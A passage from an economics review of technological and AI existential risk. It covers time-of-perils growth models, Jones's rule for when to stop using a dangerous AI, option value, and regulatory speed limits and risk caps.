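These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the parameters to make the curve easy to see. The planner also makes no sacrifice for safety until about 25 years from now, which is plainly unrealistic. They say a slightly different hazard function would fix this without changing the long-run result.

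The benefits of growth also arrive very late. In the long run, the hazard rate falls by only 0.4 percent of its value each year. With the same parameters, a society that froze its technology today would accumulate less risk than the growing one for more than two centuries. After that, the growing society would have the lower total, because the frozen society's hazard rate never falls. Someone who cares mainly about their grandchildren could therefore accept the model and still prefer to freeze technology.

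### Risk from the step to a new technology

Transition risk comes from the step to a new technology, however long that step takes. Before the first nuclear test, some physicists feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, as Works in Progress' *Securing posterity* recounts. That danger lasted only moments and did not depend on how long the bomb stayed in existence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one, a technology that destroys its inventors. In *Life and Growth* and his later models of AI, Jones also assumes that risk comes from the step to a new technology.

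Trammell and Aschenbrenner multiply the hazard rate by Ȧ^ζ, so that it also depends on the speed of progress. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly hazard and halves the number of years, which leaves the total hazard unchanged. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the yearly hazard and doubles the total. Running several risky experiments at once might be worse than running them in sequence if, for example, people learn from each one before starting the next.

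Acceleration looks better when the model includes a planner's response. Once safety measures are under way, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk whenever ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). With β and γ both at 2, the limit is 3. The limit is this high in large part because the model assumes that one safety measure can cover many experiments. That assumption is reasonable for testing wastewater for new pathogens, which works equally well however many laboratories are active, but wrong for protective equipment, which every laboratory has to buy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say this part of the paper is not a thorough study of transition risk.

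Trammell and Aschenbrenner revised their main conclusion in December 2025. The 2024 version held that acceleration typically lowers the chance of catastrophe, barring extreme policy failures or a large direct effect of speed on risk. In the new abstract, they write that the growth rate that minimises cumulative risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster technological development brings both more consumption and less risk. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes a passage from the new version that explains why the rate may also have an upper limit. If the hazard rises more than in proportion to the speed of experimentation, faster growth lowers state risk but raises transition risk, and the safest speed is where the two effects balance.

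For example, suppose state risk is 0.1 percent a year, and transition risk is also 0.1 percent a year at 2 percent growth but rises with the square of the growth rate.

| Technology growth | Years to double technology | State risk per doubling | Transition risk per doubling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% a year | 139 | 0.139 | 0.009 | 0.147 |
| 1% a year | 69 | 0.069 | 0.017 | 0.087 |
| 2% a year | 35 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.069 |
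| 4% a year | 17 | 0.017 | 0.069 | 0.087 |

Here the safest rate is 2 percent, and it would be 4 percent if state risk were four times as high. It would be zero only if existing technology were perfectly safe, as the earlier models of this trade-off assumed when they treated stopping as the safe option.

The revised conclusion is weaker than the old one and easier to believe. It does not support a general rule against slowing down, although 2PM, a business newsletter, draws one from it, because a society growing faster than the safest rate would become safer by slowing. Nobody has measured ζ, or how existential risk divides between existing technologies and new ones, so we cannot tell from the model whether the world is growing faster or slower than the safest rate. The answer may also differ by technology. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies the same division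 to AI and shows that the case for slowing depends on how much safety research achieves in the extra time.

### When dangerous technology speeds up alone

Real accelerations don't speed up every technology equally. A breakthrough in gene synthesis does not bring better vaccines forward by the same number of years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample to their own result. In it, the hazard rate is A·x, where A is the level of technology and x = (1 + t)^(−2) now represents safeguards that improve on a fixed schedule, whatever happens to technology. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, cumulative risk is 2 and humanity has a 14 percent chance of lasting forever. If it instead grows faster, as (1 + t)^1.5, cumulative risk is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

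In some growth models, safeguards respond to technology because a richer and more endangered society chooses more of them. A planner would behave this way, but markets may push the other way. Leigh argues in his Australian Treasury lecture that firms and states have strong reasons to build dangerous capabilities, which bring them profit or strategic advantage. Their reasons to build defences are weaker, since much of the benefit goes to rivals and to people not yet born. On his account, total risk depends on whether dangerous capabilities or defences grow faster, and a general increase in research spending could easily widen the gap between them.

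Speeding up some technologies more than others can also favour safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging the tools for engineering pathogens may do more good than speeding up or slowing down all research. Their argument is about technological progress in general and does not justify ignoring which technologies advance.

### Thorstad's objection and the price of safety

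According to a *Summary* of *High Risk, Low Reward*, Thorstad considers Aschenbrenner's model the best argument for a time of perils, but thinks it gets the cause of risk wrong. In the 2020 version, consumption drives the hazard rate, so a society that consumes less is safer. But the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology, and a pathogen that a small laboratory can build is no less dangerous when people consume less.

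Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model avoids this criticism. Technology now raises the hazard rate directly, and giving up consumption represents measures like banning a dangerous production process or paying for pandemic surveillance. That answers the objection as stated, but much of the disagreement still applies to the requirement that β be larger than α. This requirement means that however dangerous technology gets, a society can always make itself safer by devoting all further gains to protection. That seems right for reactors and factories, but it is far less clear for knowledge that anyone can copy, since spending may provide little protection once the knowledge is out. Trammell and Aschenbrenner impose the condition because survival is otherwise impossible in the model, which is not evidence that the condition holds.

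### A world without a planner

The planner in these models also chooses for the whole world. Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, objected to this in a 2019 discussion thread, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. He argued that if countries had solved their coordination problems and understood the risks, they could already have high consumption and very little existential risk. Otherwise, getting richer would not necessarily help, because fear of conquest can drive spending on dangerous weapons at any level of wealth.

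Two different problems are involved here, and the planner's condition helps to separate them. One is free-riding. Suppose ten equal countries each set their own safety rules. Each pays the full cost of its caution, but its caution affects only a tenth of the world's hazard. The condition for each country becomes

C^(1−γ) = β · δ · v / 10

For any given consumption and value of the future, the countries tolerate ten times the hazard that a world planner would. The hazard rate peaks higher and later, and the chance of survival is lower. But the left side still shrinks as people get richer, so the hazard rate eventually falls if γ is above 1.

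Rivalry between countries is a worse problem. A country that gives up a dangerous technology may lose its independence as well as some consumption. The loss of independence doesn't shrink with wealth, and richer countries may feel they have more to defend. If the benefit of taking risks includes protection against conquest, it can grow as fast as the value of survival, and the hazard rate may never fall. The Kuznets curve then depends more on treaties or a stable balance of power than on income.

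Competition between companies creates a similar problem. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety as they race to build AGI, or AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner in expectation, but it makes disaster more likely on one side of a cutoff and less likely on the other, so more wealth does not reliably make the race safer.

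Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that they assume good policy. They reply that slower technological progress lowers state risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of wealth. They find some encouragement in history. Three centuries ago people spent nothing on preventing man-made existential catastrophes, because almost nobody had the idea, while Ord estimated that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on existential risk, or roughly a millionth of world output. True spending is much higher, because this figure leaves out the cost of regulation and of general work on pandemics and arms control. But a rise from zero is weak evidence that safety will keep up with danger. Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley argue that governments spend far too little even by their own conventional standards.

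Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model also does not support the case for having no regulation, because growth in the model makes the world safe largely by bringing severe regulation sooner. On this point, they single out the investor Marc Andreessen's 2023 manifesto against restraints on technology.

### Ending growth in consumption

Post-growth economists such as Daniel O'Neill argue that rich countries should stop pursuing higher GDP and try to meet everyone's needs within ecological limits. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's results seem to conflict with this programme. If existing technology carries any state risk, a permanent halt makes catastrophe certain, and a gradual slowdown may do the same. For example, if technology grows as t^k, its yearly growth rate shrinks as k/t. With the simulation's parameters, humanity then has a chance of lasting forever only if k is above 5.

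But a halt to technology is different from a halt to consumption, and the hazard function treats them very differently. Substituting x = C/A gives

δ = δ̄ · C^β / A^(β−α)

Suppose people keep consumption at today's level forever and use all of technology's 2 percent annual improvement for safety. With the simulation's values, the hazard rate starts at 0.1 percent and falls by 2 percent a year. Cumulative risk is then 0.05, and the chance of survival is about 95 percent, compared with 65 percent on the path the planner chooses. The planner's path is riskier because the planner wants more consumption and discounts the future at 2 percent a year.

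This version of post-growth would be hard to achieve. After a century, people would be giving up 86 percent of what they could consume. Companies fund much of the world's research because they expect to sell more, so technology might not keep growing at 2 percent if consumption stood still. People would also need a reason to make this sacrifice other than rising incomes, which are why Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner comes to value safety.

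## How much risk could faster growth from AI justify?

US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870. Electricity, antibiotics and computers all arrived in that time without changing the long-run rate. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, still thinks AI might change that rate, because it could automate invention itself. If income per person grew by 10 percent a year, people would be about 55 times as rich after 40 years, and they might accept some danger in return.

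### Where very fast growth could come from

Growth economists describe invention with an equation for the production of ideas:

g_A ∝ R^λ / A^φ

Here g_A is the growth rate of technology, R is research effort and A is the current level of technology. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way, and φ measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. For growth to stay steady, R^λ has to rise as fast as A^φ, so technology grows at λ/φ times the growth rate of research effort. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated λ/φ at about one third, so research effort must grow by about 3 percent a year to keep technology growing by 1 percent.

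Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, show what happens if machines take over research while production still needs workers. Research effort then depends on the stock of machines, which grows with output, and output is roughly proportional to A·L, where L is the number of workers. Putting A·L in place of R gives

g_A ∝ A^(λ−φ) · L^λ

If λ is larger than φ, each advance makes the next one come faster. Economists call this explosive growth, and they call its extreme form, in which output becomes infinite at a finite date, a singularity. If λ/φ is one third, growth does not explode, and automating research only raises the long-run growth rate of technology from a third to a half of the population growth rate.

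There could still be a long burst of progress on the way. Trammell and Korinek calculate that, with software as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The total computing capacity of Nvidia chips has doubled about every ten months for six years. The ratio λ/φ also varies by field. It is about 5 for semiconductors, if that industry has gained nothing from discoveries elsewhere, and above 1 for software efficiency, so AI research could speed itself up even if most other research could not.

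Forethought's *Once AI Research Is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* estimates a chance of about 50 percent that better software alone would sustain the acceleration, and 65 percent that better chip technology alone would. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in several sectors. Each sector makes the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. In their simulation, automating all software research and 5 percent of research in the other sectors produces a singularity within six years.

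Automating production has a more certain effect, because machines can then build more machines. Land and minerals would still limit growth, but Trammell and Korinek point out that less than 5 percent of income goes to natural resources. If capital replaced all labor, its share of income would rise from 33 to 95 percent, and each percentage point of technological progress would raise output growth by roughly 20 points instead of 1.5.

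Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out in 2019 how partial automation of both activities could be enough. Let capital have an exponent of a in production and b in research:

Y ∝ A · K^a and g_A ∝ K^b / A^φ

Capital, K, grows in line with output, Y, so K is proportional to A^(1/(1−a)). Growth is explosive if b/(1−a) exceeds φ. If λ is 1 and φ is 3, which matches Bloom's ratio, machines would have to account for more than three quarters of both production and research for growth to be explosive.

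### Tasks that resist automation

That condition assumes that plentiful machine work can make up for scarce human work fairly easily. Economists measure this ease with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which the condition sets to 1. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and output depends heavily on the tasks that people do worst or most slowly, which Jones calls weak links. The idea goes back to Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*.

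Weak links can explain why a century and a half of automation has not made growth accelerate. In a version of the 2019 model with a σ of 0.5 and plenty of capital, automating 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year gives steady growth of 2 percent, even as machines take over more and more of the work.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, ask how much richer the economy would be if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of GDP. Output would be multiplied by

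(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2 percent of US GDP, so with a σ of 0.5, infinite software would raise GDP by only 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3. They put all cognitive work at a third of GDP, and with their σ, making that work infinitely productive would raise GDP by about 19 percent, a figure also reported in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). Even if 95 percent of the economy were infinitely automated, output would be less than four times its current level.

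The path of growth depends on how fast machines improve. Jones and Tonetti find that growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of the whole private economy. If every industry behaves like the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor quotes 13 percent by 2040 for Jones and Tonetti's fastest case but expects at least 30 percent, because automation could come sooner than they allow.

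Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how quickly it will arrive. Faster AI progress alone will therefore not settle their disagreement. Davidson and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. So the dispute is largely about the last tasks left to humans, and past automation provides little evidence about them.

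Weak links may delay the benefits of AI without delaying its dangers. Jones gives the example of an AI that is superhuman at software engineering. It could not make the whole economy grow at 10 percent a year, but someone could use it to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

### When to stop using a dangerous AI

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, the journal version of his 2023 working paper, derives a rule for how long to use an AI that brings both fast growth and a risk of extinction. Suppose society can run the AI for T years and then switch it off. Each year of use raises consumption at rate g and carries a hazard rate of δ. To keep the problem simple, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. If humanity survives, everyone consumes c = c₀e^(gT) forever. Expected welfare is proportional to

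e^(−δT) · u(c₀e^(gT))

Running the AI a little longer adds g·c·u′(c) to utility in every future year, and puts δ·u(c) at risk. The best time to stop is when the two are equal. Dividing both by c·u′(c) gives the rule:

v(c) = u(c) / (c·u′(c)) = g/δ

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, and it is about 6 for an average American today. Society should use the AI until v(c) rises to g/δ. Population size and the rate of pure time preference do not affect this threshold, because they multiply the gain and the loss equally.

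For the utility function in Jones's papers,

v(c) = ū · c^(γ−1) − 1/(γ−1), or v(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1

If AI brings 10 percent growth at a hazard of 1 percent a year, g/δ is 10. With γ at 1, raising v(c) from today's 6 to 10 requires log c to rise by 4, which is a 55-fold rise in consumption. With γ at 2 and today's consumption set to 1, v(c) is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57 percent higher.

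| γ | Consumption at the stopping point, δ = 1% (today = 1) | Years of use, δ = 1% | Chance of extinction, δ = 1% | Years of use, δ = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.6 | 40 | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% | 0 |

At a hazard of 2 percent a year, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should not use the AI at all. It should use the AI only if the hazard is below 1.67 percent a year, which is one sixth of the growth rate. In this simple model, γ affects how long to run the AI but not whether to start. If weak links hold growth to 4 percent, the threshold falls to 0.67 percent.

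When γ = 1, a safer AI leads society to accept more total risk, because the cumulative risk it accepts, δT, equals 1 − 6δ/g. At a yearly hazard of 0.5 percent, the rule is to run the AI for 140 years and accept a 50 percent chance of extinction in return for consumption about 1.2 million times today's. As the hazard falls towards zero, the accepted chance of extinction rises towards 63 percent. Few people would want to live by that rule, which is a reason to doubt that utility keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption at such extreme levels of wealth.

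### Infinite consumption and longer lives

In a second model, Jones assumes that society adopts the AI permanently and faces a single chance of extinction when it does so. He then finds the highest chance of extinction at which adopting is still better than continuing with 2 percent growth.

The calculation is short when γ is 2. Let D be the effective discount rate, which is pure time preference plus the death rate minus the birth rate. Jones sets it at 2 percent. With consumption growing at rate g, total welfare is

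7/D − 1/(D + g)

Without AI, this comes to 350 − 25 = 325. With 10 percent growth it is about 342. The gamble is worth taking if the chance of survival is more than 325/342, so the highest acceptable risk is 4.9 percent.

Infinite consumption would remove the second term and raise welfare to 350. The highest acceptable risk would be 7.1 percent, not much more than for 10 percent growth, because utility is already at six sevenths of its ceiling and ordinary growth would close much of the remaining gap anyway.

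| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

When γ is 1 or less, utility has no upper limit, so a planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and prefers values above 1.

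The ceiling on utility, ū, may be less fixed than the formula implies. Thomas Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* credits Philip Trammell with the point that a person with unlimited wealth can live better today than a thousand years ago, because there are more things to buy. AI might raise ū by inventing new goods. If it raised ū from 7 to 8, infinite consumption would justify a risk of about 19 percent instead of 7 percent.

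Halving mortality has a far larger effect than faster growth. In Jones's example, AI cuts the yearly chance of death from 1 to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Jones told Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* that this raises the risk people would accept from about 4 percent to 25 percent or more. The effect is so large because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does. Lower mortality reduces D from 2 to 1.5 percent, which by itself makes the future worth a third more. A gamble that multiplies the value of the future by 4/3 is worth taking at up to a 25 percent chance of losing everything.

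Once AI extends life, the acceptable risk depends heavily on the effective discount rate, D, and hardly at all on whether γ is 2 or 3. If D started at 4 percent, the same half-point fall in mortality would justify a risk of only about 12.5 percent, before counting any gain in consumption.

### Counting future people

Giving more weight to the future makes people more cautious if AI brings only wealth. When Jones lowers D from 2 to 0.55 percent, with γ at 2, the acceptable extinction risk in exchange for infinite consumption falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. As D approaches zero, so does the acceptable risk, because extinction would destroy an almost unlimited future.

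If AI also halves mortality, the result reverses. D then falls from 0.55 to 0.05 percent, which makes the future 11 times as valuable and justifies a 91 percent chance of extinction in the model. The justified risk is this high partly because the model holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. Jones shows that large risks can still be justified under a different assumption. If the same number of people are born every year and nobody discounts the future, doubling lifespans from 100 to 200 years doubles total welfare and justifies a risk of up to 50 percent.

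Both results depend on lifespans never rising without AI. If ordinary medicine would instead achieve the same doubling a century later, and humanity would otherwise last 10,000 years, adopting AI now would lengthen the lives only of people born in the first 100 of those years. The gain is 0.5 percent of total welfare, so the highest acceptable risk falls from 50 percent to 0.5 percent. People alive today cannot wait a century, so the case for accepting a large risk is much stronger if only their interests count.

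Houlden extends the stopping rule to an AI that makes the population grow at rate n while it runs. The condition becomes

v(c) = g / (δ − n)

Each percentage point of population growth offsets one percentage point of extinction hazard. With γ at 2, economic growth at 10 percent and a hazard of 1 percent, raising population growth from zero to 0.5 percent lengthens the best period of AI use from 4.5 to 11 years and increases the chance of extinction from 4 to 10 percent. If population growth (n) is as high as the hazard (δ), there is never a reason to stop using AI, even though extinction eventually becomes almost certain. This conclusion depends on adding up welfare across everyone who might live, so people who reject that sum have no reason to accept it.

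Jones's own model also treats a tenth of the population dying in a given period the same as a 10 percent chance that everyone dies, because each person faces the same danger either way. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, and counting it as worse would lower all of the acceptable risks.

### Growth without AI, and the option of a pause

In the simple model, consumption stops growing when the AI is off. Houlden lets it keep growing at 2 percent. This weakens the case for using the AI in two ways, because the AI now adds 8 percentage points of growth instead of 10 and the future it endangers is richer. With γ just above 1 and a 1 percent hazard, the best period of use falls from 37 years to 15. With γ at 2 and a discount rate of 4 percent, a year's use brings a gain worth 8 percent of consumption and an expected loss worth about 9.5 percent, so the AI is never worth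 starting. So γ does affect whether to start the AI when there is another source of growth.

Houlden also considers a six-month pause before deploying an AI that would bring 30 percent growth at a 1 percent hazard. If the pause lowers the hazard to 0.95 or 0.9 percent, the effect on welfare ranges from a loss of about 0.4 percent to a gain of 3.27 percent. The pause raises welfare only when γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the hazard falls to 0.9 percent. In the other cases, delaying faster growth lowers welfare by more than the slightly safer AI raises it.

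A six-month pause may be too short. Houlden next let the planner choose the length of the pause, with the hazard falling by 10 or 20 percent for each year of waiting. The original results included pauses of 5 and 13 years, but no pause in many cases with a higher γ. In August 2025, Houlden reported that the code had returned decisions that were better than nearby ones but not the best overall. The corrected code finds worthwhile pauses in cases where the published table shows none.

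The correction is consistent with a ceiling on utility. In Jones's simple model with γ at 2, using this AI at once raises expected welfare by about 7 percent. If people wait ten years while the hazard falls from 1 to 0.37 percent, the gain is about 10 percent, even after discounting at 2 percent a year. People lose little by waiting because most of the benefit of growth comes quickly once the AI is running. But as Houlden notes, waiting would achieve nothing if nobody used the time for safety research.

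### Who gains and who bears the risk

An extra dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one, so poorer people might accept a higher risk of extinction in exchange for growth. With γ at 2, 10 percent growth justifies starting the AI at an extinction risk of up to 4 percent a year for someone who consumes half as much as the average American, but only about 0.8 percent for someone who consumes twice as much as the average. Jones therefore expects poorer countries to be more willing to take the risk. He also warns that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person, and their decisions would expose everyone.

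The formula relies on a utility function fitted to Americans, so we cannot use it to work out how much risk the world's poor would accept. With γ at 2, utility is negative for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the US average, or about $5,700 a year. This would mean that life is worse than death for billions of people, who plainly do not see it that way.

Growth may also not reach them. Trammell and Korinek find that if machines can replace workers throughout the economy, labour's share of income falls towards zero, while wages may rise or fall. Suppose owners of capital gain 10 percent a year from AI and workers gain 2 percent. At today's average consumption, the highest acceptable hazard under the simple rule is 1.67 percent for the owners and 0.33 percent for the workers. A worker whose income did not grow would have no reason to accept any hazard, unless AI brought better health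 or public services.

Ruan (2026) objects in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that consumption and survival leave out much of what makes a life good, including relationships, meaning and control over one's own affairs. This omission matters more when utility has a ceiling, because extra wealth then adds little utility. With γ at 2, a permanent 5 percent fall in the utility of life would cancel the whole benefit of 10 percent growth, even if the AI carried no risk of extinction.

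## Waiting, learning and the pace of a dangerous technology

Jones's rule for when to stop using a dangerous AI assumes the hazard rate is known. But nobody knows how dangerous advanced AI will be, and people may learn more by waiting. Economists worked out how to value that kind of waiting in the 1970s, when they were arguing about whether to build on wild land.

### Option value

Option value is the gain from keeping a choice open until people know more. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. Arrow and Fisher concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict an activity whose damage is uncertain and irreversible.

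Suppose that adopting a technology pays 10 now and 100 later. There is a 20 percent chance that it is harmful, in which case it costs 300 later instead of paying 100, and nobody can undo the adoption. The two choices are worth

Adopt now: 10 + 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 30

Wait for the truth, then adopt only if the technology is safe: 0.8 × 100 = 80

Waiting gives up the 10 but avoids an expected loss of 60. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes the option value as a difference between two averages. If B is the later payoff from adoption, it is

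E[max(B, 0)] − max(E[B], 0) = 80 − 20 = 60

The 20 is what waiting would be worth to someone who expected to learn nothing and would have to adopt blindly later. Option value is never negative, and it does not depend on a dislike of risk, since the planner here cares only about the average. But as Fisher stresses, postponing a decision is valuable only if the decision maker learns something in the meantime. The OECD likewise applies the concept in cost-benefit analysis only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

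The example changes completely if one of them is missing.

| How people learn the truth | Can they undo adoption? | Adopt now | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| By waiting | No | 30 | 80 |
| Only by using the technology | No | 30 | 20 |
| By waiting | Yes, before the loss | 90 | 80 |
| Only by using the technology | Yes, before the loss | 90 | 20 |

Waiting is the better choice only in the first row. Much of the economic debate about slowing AI is over whether the first or second row is closer to the truth.

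### Learning from time and learning from use

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that learning about a technology's risk depends only on the passage of time. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may lead to a disaster. If a disaster comes, every sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some sectors cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that one is coming. If that chance starts at 20 percent, and the average wait for a disaster, if one is coming, is 20 years, the chance falls to 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 percent after 40.

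In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the best plan is to adopt the new technology gradually, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. In their numerical example, the old technology improves by 2 percent a year, the discount rate is 4 percent, yearly damage from a disaster is one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the new technology cannot go back to the old one. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent.

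Faster growth can call for slower adoption because the damage grows along with the technology. At a 4 percent discount rate, a permanent loss that starts at $1 a year is worth $71 today if it grows by 2.6 percent a year and $500 if it grows by 3.8 percent. The benefits grow too, but a short delay gives up only a small part of them. By Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, though, the faster-growing technology should still enter its first sectors sooner, after about nine years instead of 18, and its adoption should fall behind that of the slower-growing one only after about 22 years.

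This result holds only if the damage is large. If a disaster would do less damage to a sector than the technology produces there, faster growth makes faster adoption optimal. The effect is so strong partly because the 3.8 percent growth rate is just below the discount rate. The same calibration cannot be used with the 10 percent growth in Jones's examples, because total welfare would be infinite.

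Unregulated firms would adopt the technology too fast, since they bear only part of the damage. They might also adopt it across sectors in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A uniform tax would delay adoption without correcting the order, so Acemoglu and Lensman also consider keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date.

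Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that the case for delay depends on what he calls "lab learning". In his own model, people discover harm only by using the technology, and their chance of discovering it equals the share of the economy that has adopted it. Applied to the example above, adopting in a share x of the economy is worth

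10x + 80 − 60 × (1 − x + x²)

The 60 is the expected loss from full adoption. If people first adopt a share x, they detect the harm with probability x and are stuck with only that share. Otherwise they go on to adopt everywhere. The best initial share is 58 percent, which is worth about 40, compared with 30 for full adoption and 20 for none. Immediate full adoption is therefore the best choice in the second row of the table only if the choice is all or nothing.

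A planner who can learn from using a technology is more cautious when harm seems less likely and more willing to try it when harm seems more likely. At a 20 percent chance of harm, a planner who expected to learn nothing would adopt the technology everywhere at once, while one who learns from use would hold back. At a 30 percent chance, the first planner would never adopt it, while the second would try it in 56 percent of the economy for an expected gain of about 8. Trials could be much smaller if harm were easier to detect. If use in a tenth of the economy showed for certain whether the technology was harmful, the trial would be worth 75, almost as much as waiting to find out without using it.

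Which assumption fits AI depends on the harm. Gans accepts that laboratory tests work well for drugs and building materials, but expects them to miss harms that depend on how people respond, such as the wider effects of a new social media algorithm. He is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which society would survive. Learning from use is much less attractive when the danger is extinction, because people could learn only from warnings and smaller accidents. A small trial also may not limit the loss. If any use risked the full loss of 300, trying the technology in a tenth of the economy would be as dangerous as adopting it everywhere, and would earn less.

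### A speed limit when firms know more than the regulator

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) considers a regulator who may not know how a firm learns or what it has already learned. In the model, the firm can learn both from the passage of time and from using the technology. It takes more risk than society would like because it bears less of the harm or captures more of the gain. Once the firm has scaled up the technology, nobody can reverse it.

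They recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm can scale up the technology in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself, and revises it as new information arrives. The firm may go slower. In the example, if the truth becomes known with time, the regulator sets the cap at zero at first and removes it if the technology proves safe.

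Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this speed limit has the best worst-case guarantee of any policy. The worst case is the combination of learning process and firm preferences that leaves society worst off under a given policy. Under the speed limit, this happens when the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't and always goes as fast as the cap allows, so society does as well as if the regulator had been in control. If the firm goes slower, it has either seen bad news or decided to wait for more information. Since the firm is more willing to take risks than society, a pace that seems too fast to the firm is too fast for society as well.

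The guarantee concerns expected welfare and does not limit the chance of catastrophe. If the regulator is badly wrong about the danger, the cap will be wrong too. The proof also requires that the firm lose something when the technology is harmful. A platform that profits from disinformation does not meet that condition, and if it moved slowly, that would not be a sign of caution.

Koh and Sanguanmoo found in their earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) that a fixed tax on risky research combined with a hard quota also gives the best guarantee when firms learn only by doing. The advantage of the adaptive limit is that a regulator would still want to keep to it later. They prove that no other policy with the full guarantee has this property, at least when the technology has a finite number of levels. They leave open who should set the limits and how to enforce them.

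### A cap on risk and a cap on delay

Waiting can also give people time to make a technology safer. Gan studies this in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, published in November 2026. In the paper, an AI laboratory divides its computing power among serving customers, making its models more capable and researching safety. A regulator wants to promise that the monthly hazard rate will not exceed a cap and that each level of capability will arrive by a deadline, since a long delay could let a rival take the lead.

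The monthly hazard rate is

δ = [h(F) + k(F) · Ḟ] · e^(−S)

F is the capability of the best model and Ḟ is its rate of increase. The term h(F) is state risk and k(F) · Ḟ is transition risk. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase of 0.69 in S halves the hazard.

Gan's scenario begins when AI can do all software engineering and ends when it outperforms the best human experts at nearly everything. At full speed this takes 18 months, with half of computing power going to capability research and 5 percent to safety. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state risk is 57 times the cap, so safety research has to halve it 5.8 times. If all computing power went to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the whole reduction about 17. The deadline allows 30 months, the original 18 plus a year's delay. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive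 as Gan assumes, no policy could meet both the cap and the deadline.

One policy that can keep them is to spend a year only on safety research and then follow the original development path. Computing power quadruples during that year, so the laboratory can follow the path with an eighth of its computers instead of half and use the rest for safety research. This works if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed.

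| Policy | Productivity of safety research (assumed value = 1) | Chance of catastrophe | Loss of customer services over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 1 | 75% | None |
| A year of safety research, then all spare computing power to safety | 0.69 | 8% | 13% |
| The same policy | 1 | 2% | 13% |
| The cheapest policy of this type that keeps both promises | 1 | 8% | 4.1% |

The comparison between 8 and 75 percent understates the benefit, because the 8 percent comes from a case in which safety research is less productive. The five-year loss of 13 percent makes the sacrifice look small, but customers get nothing for the first 30 months. The loss is modest only because services are so much larger by the end of the five years.

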